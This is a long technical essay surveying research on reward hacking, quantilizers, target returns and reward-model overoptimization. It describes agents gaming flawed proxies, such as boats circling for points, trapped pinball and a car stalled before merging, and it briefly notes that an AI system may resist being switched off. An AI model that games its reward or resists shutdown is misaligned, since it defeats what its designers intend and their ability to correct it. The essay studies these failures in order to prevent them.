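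The experiment produced such overlaps. Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92, and a quantilising agent that settled on a goal tile would have averaged about 0.90. A target could separate the two only if the policy followed it very closely. The problem is even clearer with the softmax agents, which had a middling observed reward of 0.66 but spent most of their time on the corrupt tile. An agent that avoided the corrupt tile could earn an observed and true reward of 0.66 by spending 70 percent of its time on a goal tile and the rest on empty ones. But if the records came only from the softmax agents, a target of 0.66 would reproduce their true reward of 0.11.

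#### Many routes to the same exploit

Few real tasks let an agent collect a high reward by staying in one state, so it usually has to choose among policies or trajectories. Everitt and colleagues warn that sampling from the highest-scoring policies often fails. If one corrupt state has a high reward and many ways to enter and leave it, most of the highest-scoring policies may exploit that same state by different routes.

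A parent commenting on *Explained simply*, a short forum introduction to quantilizers, had a similar worry. The parent's children earn points for trying new foods and often argue that a trivial change makes an old food new. The parent asked whether a superintelligence could likewise generate thousands of slight variations on one dangerous action, so that a random choice would probably hit one of them. The reply was that the quantilizer samples from a model of people or experts whom the designer trusts, rather than from a list it writes itself. That answer is sound as long as the model is accurate. In recorded data, however, an exploit can have many variants because many agents found it, which makes k large.

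Moderate bands have the same weakness, since an agent can enter a corrupt state late or leave it early and finish with a middling total. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general quantilising agent to avoid this. It assigns each candidate policy a set of states that doesn't overlap with the others, and each state must supply a minimum share of that policy's reward. The agent picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy it belongs to. A policy that draws its reward from many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that relies on a single state.

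The procedure requires estimates for every possible policy, and the researchers describe it as purely theoretical. Still, it suggests a practical check a designer could make before choosing a band or a top fraction, which is to look at where the trajectories in it earned their points.

For the boat race, the researchers expected quantilising to work well. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than a winning strategy, so an agent could choose among a large range of winning policies by giving up only about that much score. An agent with a target of 100 gives up the same amount, and the target excludes the circling boats completely if none of them finishes with that score.

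They also considered wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Wireheading may earn far more reward than normal behaviour and require rare, deliberate sequences of actions. In that case, a quantilizer would seldom choose it, and a moderate target would exclude it unless an agent in the recorded data had given itself a moderate reward.

### Dropping the top of the range

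A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options, even though many people would distrust them most. One compromise is to drop the top few percent and choose from the rest of the top fraction. The next table compares average true returns for this trimmed quantilizer and the other two rules, again for a standard normal U and k = 0.1. The trimmed version samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

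| Where the hidden cost falls | Moderate band | Top tenth | Top tenth without the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all trajectories | 0.89 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Only on the top 1% | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| Evenly on the top 10% | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only on the moderate band | 0.00 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| Only between the 90th and 99th percentiles | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Trimming lowers the average proxy return by 0.1. It also lowers the guarantee from 0.75 to 0.54, because the trimmed version samples from a smaller part of D and an adversary can concentrate the hidden cost there. But if the hidden cost falls only on the top 1 percent, the trimmed version earns more than twice as much as the ordinary quantilizer.

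The trimmed quantilizer also beats the moderate band in that case. The band is better only if the hidden cost extends well below the trimmed part. If the cost is spread evenly over the top 2 percent of trajectories, the trimmed quantilizer still earns 1.10. If it is spread over the top 5 percent, the trimmed quantilizer earns 0.77, which is less than the band earns. The two rules earn the same at about 2.5 percent. A designer who believes that only the most extreme scores are suspect should therefore remove those scores and keep the rest of the top fraction.

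AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* reaches a cautious version of this conclusion. It says that trimming would probably make a system safer if the utility function is sensible and the base distribution is good, but that nobody could prove this without many extra assumptions about one or the other. Such assumptions are necessary because trimming always lowers the guarantee under Taylor's premises alone, as the table shows.

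The parent who commented on *Explained simply* also suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth. In the example above, this lowers the average proxy return from 1.75 to 1.30 and leaves the limit on expected hidden cost unchanged. The reply was that the lower range would usually contain bad actions too, so the change wouldn't help much in practice. That is a guess about typical distributions, but the cases where gaming raised the proxy return of poor work support it.

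Trimming may also remove the results a designer most wants. A result at the 95th percentile is good enough for stacking blocks, but when the task is finding a new cancer treatment, genuine successes may be as rare in the data as exploits and score just as high. A rule that discards the top 1 percent would then discard the successes along with the exploits.

#### A case where trimming is the best rule

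Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) describes a different kind of knowledge that can justify trimming. Gillen assumes that the designer has a probability distribution over the true value of each policy, which may be precise for some policies and vague for others. The designer also knows that the average of −log φ on ordinary behaviour is at most some number B, where φ is the probability density that the distribution gives to the true value. This average measures how well the distributions predict true values, and a designer could estimate B from examples kept out of training.

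Gillen then looks for the rule with the highest average true value in the worst case the bound allows. The bound loosens as the rule departs further from D. If the designer instead knows a limit on the average distance between the proxy and the true value, as in Taylor's analysis, the best rule is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's bound, the best rule is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes excludes the top-scoring options because their estimates are too noisy.

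The difference comes from how much error the bound allows for each option. Under Taylor's limit, overstating an option by one point uses up the same amount of the allowed error for all equally common options. Under Gillen's, the amount depends on how precise the estimate is. If the estimate is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a true value that lies d below its mean adds d²/(2σ²) to the loss. An error of 1 adds 50 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.5 when σ is 1. In the worst case, the errors therefore fall on options with imprecise estimates, and the best rule may avoid those options.

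Gillen found the trimmed rules by numerical optimisation on artificial examples, with an invented bound more than ten times the actual average loss. These examples are evidence that trimming can be optimal, but not of how often real proxies have this form. The reasoning also supports removing vague estimates anywhere in the range, including the middle. A moderate target makes sense on these grounds if the designer's estimates are precise for middling scores and vague for high ones, which is plausible when most of the checked examples have middling scores.

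The *AISC team report* includes an example called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", in which three heavy-tailed sources of error with different averages make the true return rise and fall several times as the score increases. Some of the dips occur at intermediate scores. A software bug that adds a fixed number of points could cause such a dip by moving many poor trajectories to the same part of the scale. Excluding the highest scores wouldn't remove the dip, and a moderate target might land in it. A quantilizer averages over many scores, so one dip does less harm.

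### Plotting hidden cost against the score

On a graph with proxy return on the horizontal axis and hidden cost on the vertical axis, each trajectory in D is a point. A moderate target selects the points in a narrow vertical strip in the middle, a quantilizer selects all points to the right of a vertical line, and a trimmed quantilizer selects those in a vertical strip near the right-hand edge.

In a favourable case, most points form a large cloud with mediocre scores and low costs. A thinner tail extends to higher scores, still at low cost, until a few points at its far end rise to very high costs. A quantilizer does well if its cutoff line falls at the start of the tail. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly returns mediocre work from the cloud, and if q is too small, it returns only the costly points at the far end. A moderate target avoids the costly points but also misses the good,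 honest work in the tail, unless the designer places the target strip over that part of the tail.

In an unfavourable case, cost rises with score across the whole cloud, and no trajectory combines a high score with a low cost. Any q far below 1 is then unsafe. A moderate target is better than the top fraction if the cost rises by more than a point for each point of score, and worse if it rises by less. The main problem is the proxy itself, so a designer would probably gain more from replacing it than from choosing a better target.

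A designer could also select every option that scores within a set percentage of the maximum, however rare such options are. This rule excludes mediocre work, but if an exploit scores far above everything else, the exploit may be the only option left. In the boat race, where the maximum is 120, only the circling boats score within 10 percent of it. A 20 percent margin includes every boat that scores at least 96, and most of those may race as intended.

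One way to make the graph more favourable is to cap the proxy at a level that ordinary, safe behaviour can reach. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make one paperclip, gives it wire and simple tools, and sets the reward at 1 for any positive number of paperclips. Many harmless plans then earn the maximum, so no exploit can score higher, and a random choice among the best plans will probably be harmless. Kolb's proposal for training a quantilizer also smoothly caps the return at the threshold β.

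With this kind of cap, the highest score is the right target, because any lower score would come from plans that failed to make the paperclip or from partial credit for something else.

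## What have experiments shown?

No one seems to have published the most direct experiment, which would train a return-conditioned policy on records scored by a flawed proxy, run it with low, moderate and high targets, and compare the true returns. The closest published experiments train language models to reach a set score instead of the highest one. Other studies test quantilizers, limit how hard a system optimises its proxy, or give return-conditioned policies a wrong reward but only a high target.

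### Quantilizers that imitate human players

Carey altered three games so that the agent received a proxy in place of the reward that measured its performance.

| Game | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | −1 per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
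| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The reinforcement learners maximised the proxy. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of the human trajectories. An ordinary imitator learned from all the trajectories.

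In every game, the reinforcement learner earned a high proxy return but a low true return, and the quantilizers beat the learner. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation, but those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the comparison with the reinforcement learner and, in Hopper, with imitation.

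Quantilizers should have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games in which the proxy never understates the true reward, so that Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey gives two reasons why a trained quantilizer may fall short of the guarantee. It has only a sample from D, and the network only approximates the behaviour it should copy. Both problems were probably severe here. The top hundredth of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for learning pinball from screen images. The proxy return also showed no clear trend as q fell, so the networks weren't reliably reproducing high-scoring play. The result is better evidence about the difficulty of imitation from few examples than about the proxy. A return-conditioned policy might do better because it trains on all the recorded games.

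Carey didn't test a moderate target, but the Hopper data suggest that one would probably have produced a lower true return than a high target. Among the human players, forward lean went together with good performance, so true return tended to rise with the proxy in the recorded play. An agent that maximises lean falls over, but the players didn't show that behaviour.

### Limits on how hard a system optimises

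Much of the evidence that true reward peaks and then falls comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided the cost of collecting human ratings by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. Overoptimisation persisted in this setting, although larger proxies and more training data reduced it.

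Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation mainly by the KL divergence from the initial model. They explained in the comments on the forum post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they did so mostly because earlier work had. A model's divergence doesn't determine the score of any individual answer, so the divergence at which true reward peaks doesn't identify a safe score.

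#### Choosing the best of several answers

More recent work studies systems that select among a model's answers without changing the model. The simplest rule, best-of-n, returns the highest-scoring of n answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways the average true reward can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

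They derive this list from a theorem that the average has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.07 for 30 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true-return curve itself has at most one turning point.

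Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top few percent of answers, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. As expected, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. A softer rule, which sometimes returns an answer with a lower proxy score, reduced this fall. Even when only the top 5 percent of answers were misleading, a well-tuned version of the rule gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

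This setup helps to show how a limit on optimisation differs from a target. Suppose, as a simplified version, that an answer's true reward equals its proxy percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to the 95th percentile. Above that, it falls in a straight line to 0. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (n + 1)

Best-of-n peaks at 0.72 for n = 6 and drops to 0.34 for n = 50. A policy with a target at the 95th percentile earns 0.95, and any target between about the 72nd and 96th percentiles beats the best choice of n. Best-of-n does worse because, whatever the value of n, it sometimes returns a mediocre answer when all the draws are poor and sometimes a misleading one when a draw lands at the very top. But a target at the median earns only 0.5, less than best-of-n with a sensible n.

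Aiming for a moderate return can move a policy further from D than best-of-n does, as measured by KL divergence, the usual measure of how strongly a policy has been optimised. If a share α of D has the target return, the idealised policy's KL divergence from D is log(1/α), which is 2.30 when α is a tenth. For best-of-n, Wahi gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 for n = 10. With standard normal proxy returns, best-of-10 averages 1.54, whereas the moderate band from the earlier examples averages 0.99. The moderate policy's advantage is that it never returns an answer from the extreme top of the proxy returns.

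Khalaf and colleagues also used proxies with natural errors. They trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs labelled by an established reward model, in some runs with 25 percent label noise. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best policy was the original model with no selection, so a moderate target offers no special protection in that case.

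Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n needs true scores for a sample of answers. Their experiment used a data set with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all with gold scores. They compared selection rules, not fixed target scores. Adding proxy scores to the data would let researchers plot the true-return curve for each prompt and see the true return from a moderate target.

### Language models trained towards a set score

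Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues came closer to testing a target in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two proxies. One, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched the reply in the original conversation. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity as the true score.

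The researchers first maximised each of the two proxies alone. Both times, the true score rose and then fell, and they called the proxy value at the peak the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of values for the two proxies together. This pair differed from the two separate peaks, and training towards it worked better than training towards them. A designer who combines several proxies therefore can't set each target on its own.

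They then compared several ways of using these values:

- Ordinary training maximised a weighted sum of the proxies, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- A target-only method penalised the squared distance between each proxy and its proxy point.
- A ceiling method maximised the proxies but tried to keep each one below its proxy point.
- A floor method kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each proxy to reach at least its proxy point.
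- A combined method also stayed close to the original but required each proxy to equal its proxy point.

The floor and combined methods had the best true scores, with the combined method slightly ahead at the end. Under the floor method, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference. The ceiling method did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

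The target-only method also did worse than the combined one, although both aimed at the same scores. This suggests that a score target works better when something also keeps the model near its original behaviour, as imitation does in a return-conditioned policy. But the two methods also differed in how they weighted the two proxies. The combined method adjusted the weights during training, while the target-only method used fixed weights chosen after ten trial runs. Moskovitz and colleagues think the adjustable weights caused the better results.

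When the targets were 10 percent below the proxy points, the true score improved faster at first but levelled off lower. Targets 10 percent above pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and the true score was again worse. A somewhat low target therefore lowers the final true score even when the proxy is known to fail higher up. The experiment supports setting targets where the true score peaks, which the researchers could find only because they could measure the true score.

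#### A target for the average

Moskovitz and colleagues set targets for the average proxy score, not for each reply. The difference can be large. Among all policies with a given average score, the one closest to D in KL divergence gives each output y a probability proportional to

D(y) × exp(λU(y))

where λ is whatever number produces the required average. If U is standard normal under D and the required average is 1, the scores under this policy are normal with mean 1 and the same spread as before. About 2.3 percent of outputs then score above 3, compared with 0.13 percent under D. An idealised return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 produces none of them. If the proxy fails mainly above 3, an average target makes those failures 17 times as common, while a target for each output removes them.

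*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model based on a language model and uses a gold model to measure true quality. The researchers repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value. This makes sense if true return falls faster above the peak than it rises below it, as in the earlier examples.

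#### A separate target for each answer

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, needed no measure of true quality to set their targets. Each prompt in their data came with a human answer, and they trained the model to match that answer's proxy score. For a model answer y and a human answer h, the training reward was

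−(U(y) − U(h))²

An answer that scores too high is therefore penalized as much as one that scores too low by the same amount. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a moderate target, meaning a score that ordinary human work achieves.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model continued positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the proxy reward. A larger language model then judged whether each review was positive (success) and whether it seemed human-written (naturalness).

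| Source of the reviews | Average proxy reward | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Original model | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Imitation of human reviews | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximising the proxy | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximising with a weak KL penalty | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximising with a stronger KL penalty | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Matching the human score | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

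Maximising the proxy ruined the writing. Matching the human score prevented this and produced positive reviews far more often than imitation did. But maximising with a weak KL penalty did at least as well on both writing quality and positive reviews, at a much higher proxy score of 2.52. Evidently a score that high did no harm as long as the model stayed near its original behaviour, so in this experiment limiting optimisation worked as well as setting a target. The target's practical advantage was that it didn't require searching for the right penalty.

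Rita and colleagues warn that the judge's ratings depend heavily on how they worded its instructions and are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures. The drop to 0.09 is an extreme failure, but small differences in this table, such as the one between 0.68 and 0.74, mean little.

In a second task, summarising Reddit posts, the target made almost no difference because the proxy didn't fail. Maximising the proxy reward gave an average of 5.64, well above the 4.14 of human summaries, and the judge rated 98 percent of the resulting summaries natural. Aiming for the human score instead gave 97 percent.

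#### The same score by another route

The summaries also show that a model can match human scores without writing as people do. Human summaries averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The model that matched their scores averaged 138, and the judge called 87 percent of its summaries verbose, compared with 41 percent of the human ones. The proxy did not account for brevity, and a moderate score on it did not keep the summaries short. Their average length fell to 39 tokens only when Rita and colleagues added a second target, for length.

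A third experiment shows the same effect more strongly. The proxy was the average log-probability that the original model assigned to a text, so predictable text scored well. Maximising it produced repetitive loops of text with a naturalness of 0.01. Training the model to match the human score instead brought its average proxy score to −1.94, against −1.95 for people. Yet naturalness reached only 0.33, compared with 0.73 for human text and 0.20 for the original model. One continuation about a historic stone house in Illinois said, with no apparent connection to the rest, that it had hosted amateur fencing championships. Ordinary adjustments to how the original model samples its words did just as well, with no further training.

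These models searched for any text with the right score, so they could reach that score in ways no person had. A return-conditioned policy imitates recorded behavior, which should make this less likely if the records are good. But it may have trouble reaching the target. The model that only imitated human summaries learned their length, at 44 tokens, but its average proxy reward was 0.03, compared with 4.14 for the summaries it imitated.

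### Images generated for a target score

Some generative models take a desired score as input and produce a single object instead of a sequence of actions. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies diffusion models of this kind, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The paper assumes a designer has many unlabelled examples and a few labelled with noisy measurements of the true reward. The designer trains a proxy on the labelled examples, uses it to score the unlabelled ones, and trains the diffusion model to produce examples with a requested score.

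In simulations, the true reward of the generated examples followed the target while the target was small, then fell as the target rose further. According to the theory, the fall comes from a shift away from the training data. A higher target requires rarer examples, for which the proxy is based on less data, and the generated examples may also fall outside the region where real ones lie.

In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024), Yuan and colleagues tried targets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with an existing image generator and the prompt "A nice photo". They used a randomly generated model as the true reward, so they knew its value for every image. Higher targets raised the proxy's predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. In a further set of images, higher targets made the pictures more colourful and eventually damaged their quality. Yuan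 and colleagues conclude that a designer must balance these benefits and harms when choosing the target.

This is real evidence that a lower target can reduce the proxy's error, but the method mixes a target with a limit on optimisation. At each step, the generator changes image x in proportion to

g × (y − μ(x)) × ∇μ(x)

where y is the target, μ(x) is the predicted reward, ∇μ(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and g is a strength that the researchers varied from 25 to 400. If the prediction starts at 1, a target of 16 pushes the image 15 times as hard as a target of 2. The push stops once the prediction reaches the target, which never happens if the target is out of reach. A very high target therefore turns the generator into a maximiser, and part of the benefit of a lower one comes simply from pushing less.

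The errors here also come from a proxy that extrapolates beyond its data. The results support keeping the target within the range of the data, which is the usual advice for return-conditioned policies. They provide little evidence about exploits that are already common in the data at moderate scores.

### Return-conditioned policies with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained return-conditioned policies on misspecified rewards but never varied the target. They tested five algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, including the Decision Transformer, on simulated robots. They replaced the true reward in the data with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with its negative. For the Decision Transformer, they drew each target from the returns of the top 10 percent of trajectories, ranked by the altered reward.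 An idealised policy would then be a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

With the negated reward, V = −U, so the true return always falls as the target rises, and any reduction in the target should help. A policy that faithfully followed its high target would imitate the worst tenth of the records. Yet the Decision Transformer was mostly insensitive to reward quality on the records of walking and hopping robots where longer episodes had higher true returns.

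Random rewards are less harmful on those records than they sound. Each step's reward averages 0.5, so the return mostly measures how long the robot stayed upright, which is a fair proxy for how well it moved.

By contrast, in 15 tasks where a robot arm had to reach a goal, such as opening a drawer, random rewards generally gave failed attempts higher returns, because failed attempts ran for the full 500 steps while successful ones ended early. If at least a tenth of the records for a task were failures, a policy that faithfully followed these targets would mostly imitate the failures. But the Decision Transformer's success rate was almost the same under every reward.

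Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Decision Transformer doesn't explicitly maximise returns. The results with zero reward suggest a simpler explanation. When every trajectory has a return of zero, the target carries no information and the policy can only imitate the records as a whole. If the other rewards lead to the same success rate, the target probably doesn't affect the policy there either. That protects the policy from a bad target, but a moderate target would also change nothing.

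This fits the weak response to targets that Yang and Zhang found on the running robot. They also describe an opposite problem in newer variants that learn from a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward that follows each action. These variants often move towards the actions with the highest estimated value, whatever the target. With a misspecified proxy, a designer could set a moderate target and still get something close to a maximiser.

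Yang and Zhang's own model, Q-Align DT, also uses a Q-function, but only to penalise the model during training when a higher target leads it to choose an action with a lower estimated value. The model followed its targets much more closely than earlier versions, and Yang and Zhang could make the running robot match different speeds by changing only the target. They used standard benchmark rewards, so their experiments did not include a flawed proxy. A model of this kind would be a better subject for the missing experiment, because its true returns would depend on the target and not just on the average of the records.

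## How can a designer find the point where the proxy breaks?

Whether a target is moderate depends on the proxy score at which true return starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues could locate that point because they could measure true return throughout. A designer who has only proxy returns can't locate it, no matter how many of them are recorded.

The distribution of proxy returns alone can't show a designer where the proxy breaks. Suppose that in two tasks, the proxy returns in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the first, the true return always equals the proxy return, so the best target is 100. In the second, the two are equal up to 70, but above that each further point of proxy return lowers the true return by one point, so the best target is 70 and a target of 100 yields a true return of only 40. The same problem can arise with any proxy, because a designer can convert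 its scores into percentiles, which are evenly spread by definition. Khalaf and colleagues use this conversion to simplify their analysis, and all four patterns they describe remain possible after it.

Even the study of the Regents exams, which found inflation from score data alone, relied on knowing where the cutoffs were and assuming that honest scores would follow a smooth curve. Without some idea of what honest scores would look like, a designer can't tell what caused a bump in the distribution.

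Watching the proxy during training may not reveal the breaking point either. *EvalStop* (2026), a proposal for scheduling training jobs on shared computers, describes a job whose reward-model score keeps rising after its results on an outside benchmark have begun to fall. Wahi adds that even true scores may show no turning point, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work.

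### Checking records at several scores

The most direct solution is to pick some records near each candidate target and have someone evaluate their true return carefully. If 2 percent of the trajectories at a given score are gaming, a sample of n contains none of them with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the designer needs

n = log(0.05) / log(0.98) ≈ 149

Finding one example is the cheapest goal. Other goals need more labels, assuming the evaluator makes no mistakes.

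| Goal at a score where 2 percent of trajectories are gaming | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 95 percent chance of finding an example | 149 |
| 99 percent chance of finding an example | 228 |
| Estimate the share to within 1 percentage point | about 750 |
| Distinguish it from a score where the share is 4 percent | about 1,140 at each score |

The last row assumes a standard test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing five candidate targets takes five times as much evaluation, and evaluator mistakes increase that further. An evaluator who wrongly flags 2 percent of honest work will produce about as many false alarms as real detections.

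A 2 percent share need not rule out a target, though. If each gaming trajectory loses a hidden 120 points of true return, as in the boat race, gaming lowers the average by only 2.4 points, and a target of 100 is still better than a target of 90 with no gaming. The designer needs to know the average true return at each score, which can be easier to estimate. In the earlier example with rare large errors, the average rises from 1.52 to 1.80 between scores of 2 and 3, then drops to 0.65 at a score of 4. By the same statistical standard, detecting the drop takes about 20 labels at each score, while detecting the rise takes about 180. A designer can therefore find a steep drop with few labels, without knowing exactly where the peak is.

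Records may be scarcer than labels. In that example, only about one record in 570 has a score within 0.25 of 4, so collecting 20 of them requires more than 11,000 records. Stopping the checks at the first decline is also unwise, because the curve can have more than one peak.

#### Buying a better proxy

A designer could instead spend the labels on improving the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied proxies trained on M comparisons, in each of which a judge picks the better of two responses. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

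√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows from the original model. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number grows. If the amount of data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons takes about a trillion. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model as the judge.

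Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For an idealised return-conditioned policy, K is log(1/α), where α is the share of the data with the target return. The rule would allow any target that at least one in every pM records achieved. This is a rough ceiling on useful selection, and a target below it isn't necessarily safe. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve and that the proxy's errors come from too little data about the right goal. If the proxy and the judge both overlook what the designer cares about, more comparisons won't repair the proxy.

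### Assuming a limit on the error

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show how a designer can use a known limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. They treat a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A second list, the occupancy measure, records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results gives the policy's expected return.

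Each list can be treated as an arrow or a point in a space with many dimensions, so the proxy and the true reward form an angle θ. The researchers first remove differences between rewards that can't affect how policies rank. If the angle is then 0, the two rewards rank all policies identically. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training that starts inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and the true return rises too if θ is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the true return may fall in that direction.

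Their main theorem compares any two policies, A and B. Changing from A to B can't lower the true return, for any true reward within angle θ of the proxy, exactly when

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance between their occupancy measures) ≥ L sin θ

where L is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. For θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. For θ = 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate drops to 17 percent of the maximum.

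The theorem covers any two policies, so a designer could also use it to compare two targets. Suppose L is 1 and θ is at most 30 degrees. If a higher target gains 3 points of proxy return and moves the occupancy measure by a distance of 5, the rate is 0.6 and the change is safe. If the next increase gains only 2 points over the same distance, return would fall under some permitted true reward, so a cautious designer would not raise the target again.

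The researchers tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any permitted true reward would decrease, even though most of the others would still increase.

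The designer also has to know θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires labels. Overestimating θ only makes the rule more cautious than necessary, but underestimating it can, in the worst case, lead to a result as bad as training without the rule.

### Stopping when things get worse

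Neth considers a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". The designer builds the best proxy available, optimises it, stops when true value starts to fall, and tries to build a better proxy. The designer only needs to sense whether things are getting better or worse, not measure true value. This approach doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, because true value may fall immediately.

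With a return-conditioned policy, the designer could raise the target in small steps and watch the results. The designer could undo a step by entering the previous target, without retraining, but this would not reverse any harm already done.

Neth doubts that people can reliably notice a decline. If value depends on things nobody can measure, whether it is rising or falling may be as hard to judge as how large it is, and some effects of optimisation appear only after a delay. A decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster or an adversary, while the optimisation is helping. Laws or institutions can give people reasons to keep optimising a proxy after it has failed, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth nevertheless considers the approach plausible for public policy, and thinks that making AI systems accept being switched off is probably easier than constructing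 an ideal proxy.

*EvalStop* automates the same idea by ending a training job when results on an outside evaluation get worse. Nobody has to monitor the job, but the evaluation is usually another benchmark and may leave out the same things as the proxy.

Gradual steps also give little protection if the true reward falls suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, Covid policy, an Atari game and blood glucose control. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as capability grew, and in four of those the fall was abrupt.

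In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed, but the designer wanted short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway by slightly slowing the others. Larger ones stopped the car before it merged, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. The designer could not have foreseen this from how the smaller networks drove. Raising the target could cause an equally abrupt change if the exploit appears in the records only above a certain score.

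Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### What a correlation can guarantee

A proxy can correlate with the true reward and still be gamed. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including some where agents gamed the proxy, and it often remained high even in trained agents. The correlation was still informative, since the most strongly correlated proxies led to no gaming and the negatively correlated ones led to the most.

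In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward can fail, and how much protection it offers. They measure this correlation under a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, high speeds go with short commutes. An optimised policy moves into situations that the base policy rarely reaches, such as a car parked on a ramp, where the correlation may not hold.

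Let ρ be the correlation, and let G be the gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations. They use χ², another measure of how much two distributions differ, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily than KL divergence does. The gain in true return, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/ρ) × (G − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

If this is positive, the new policy is certain to be better than the base policy.

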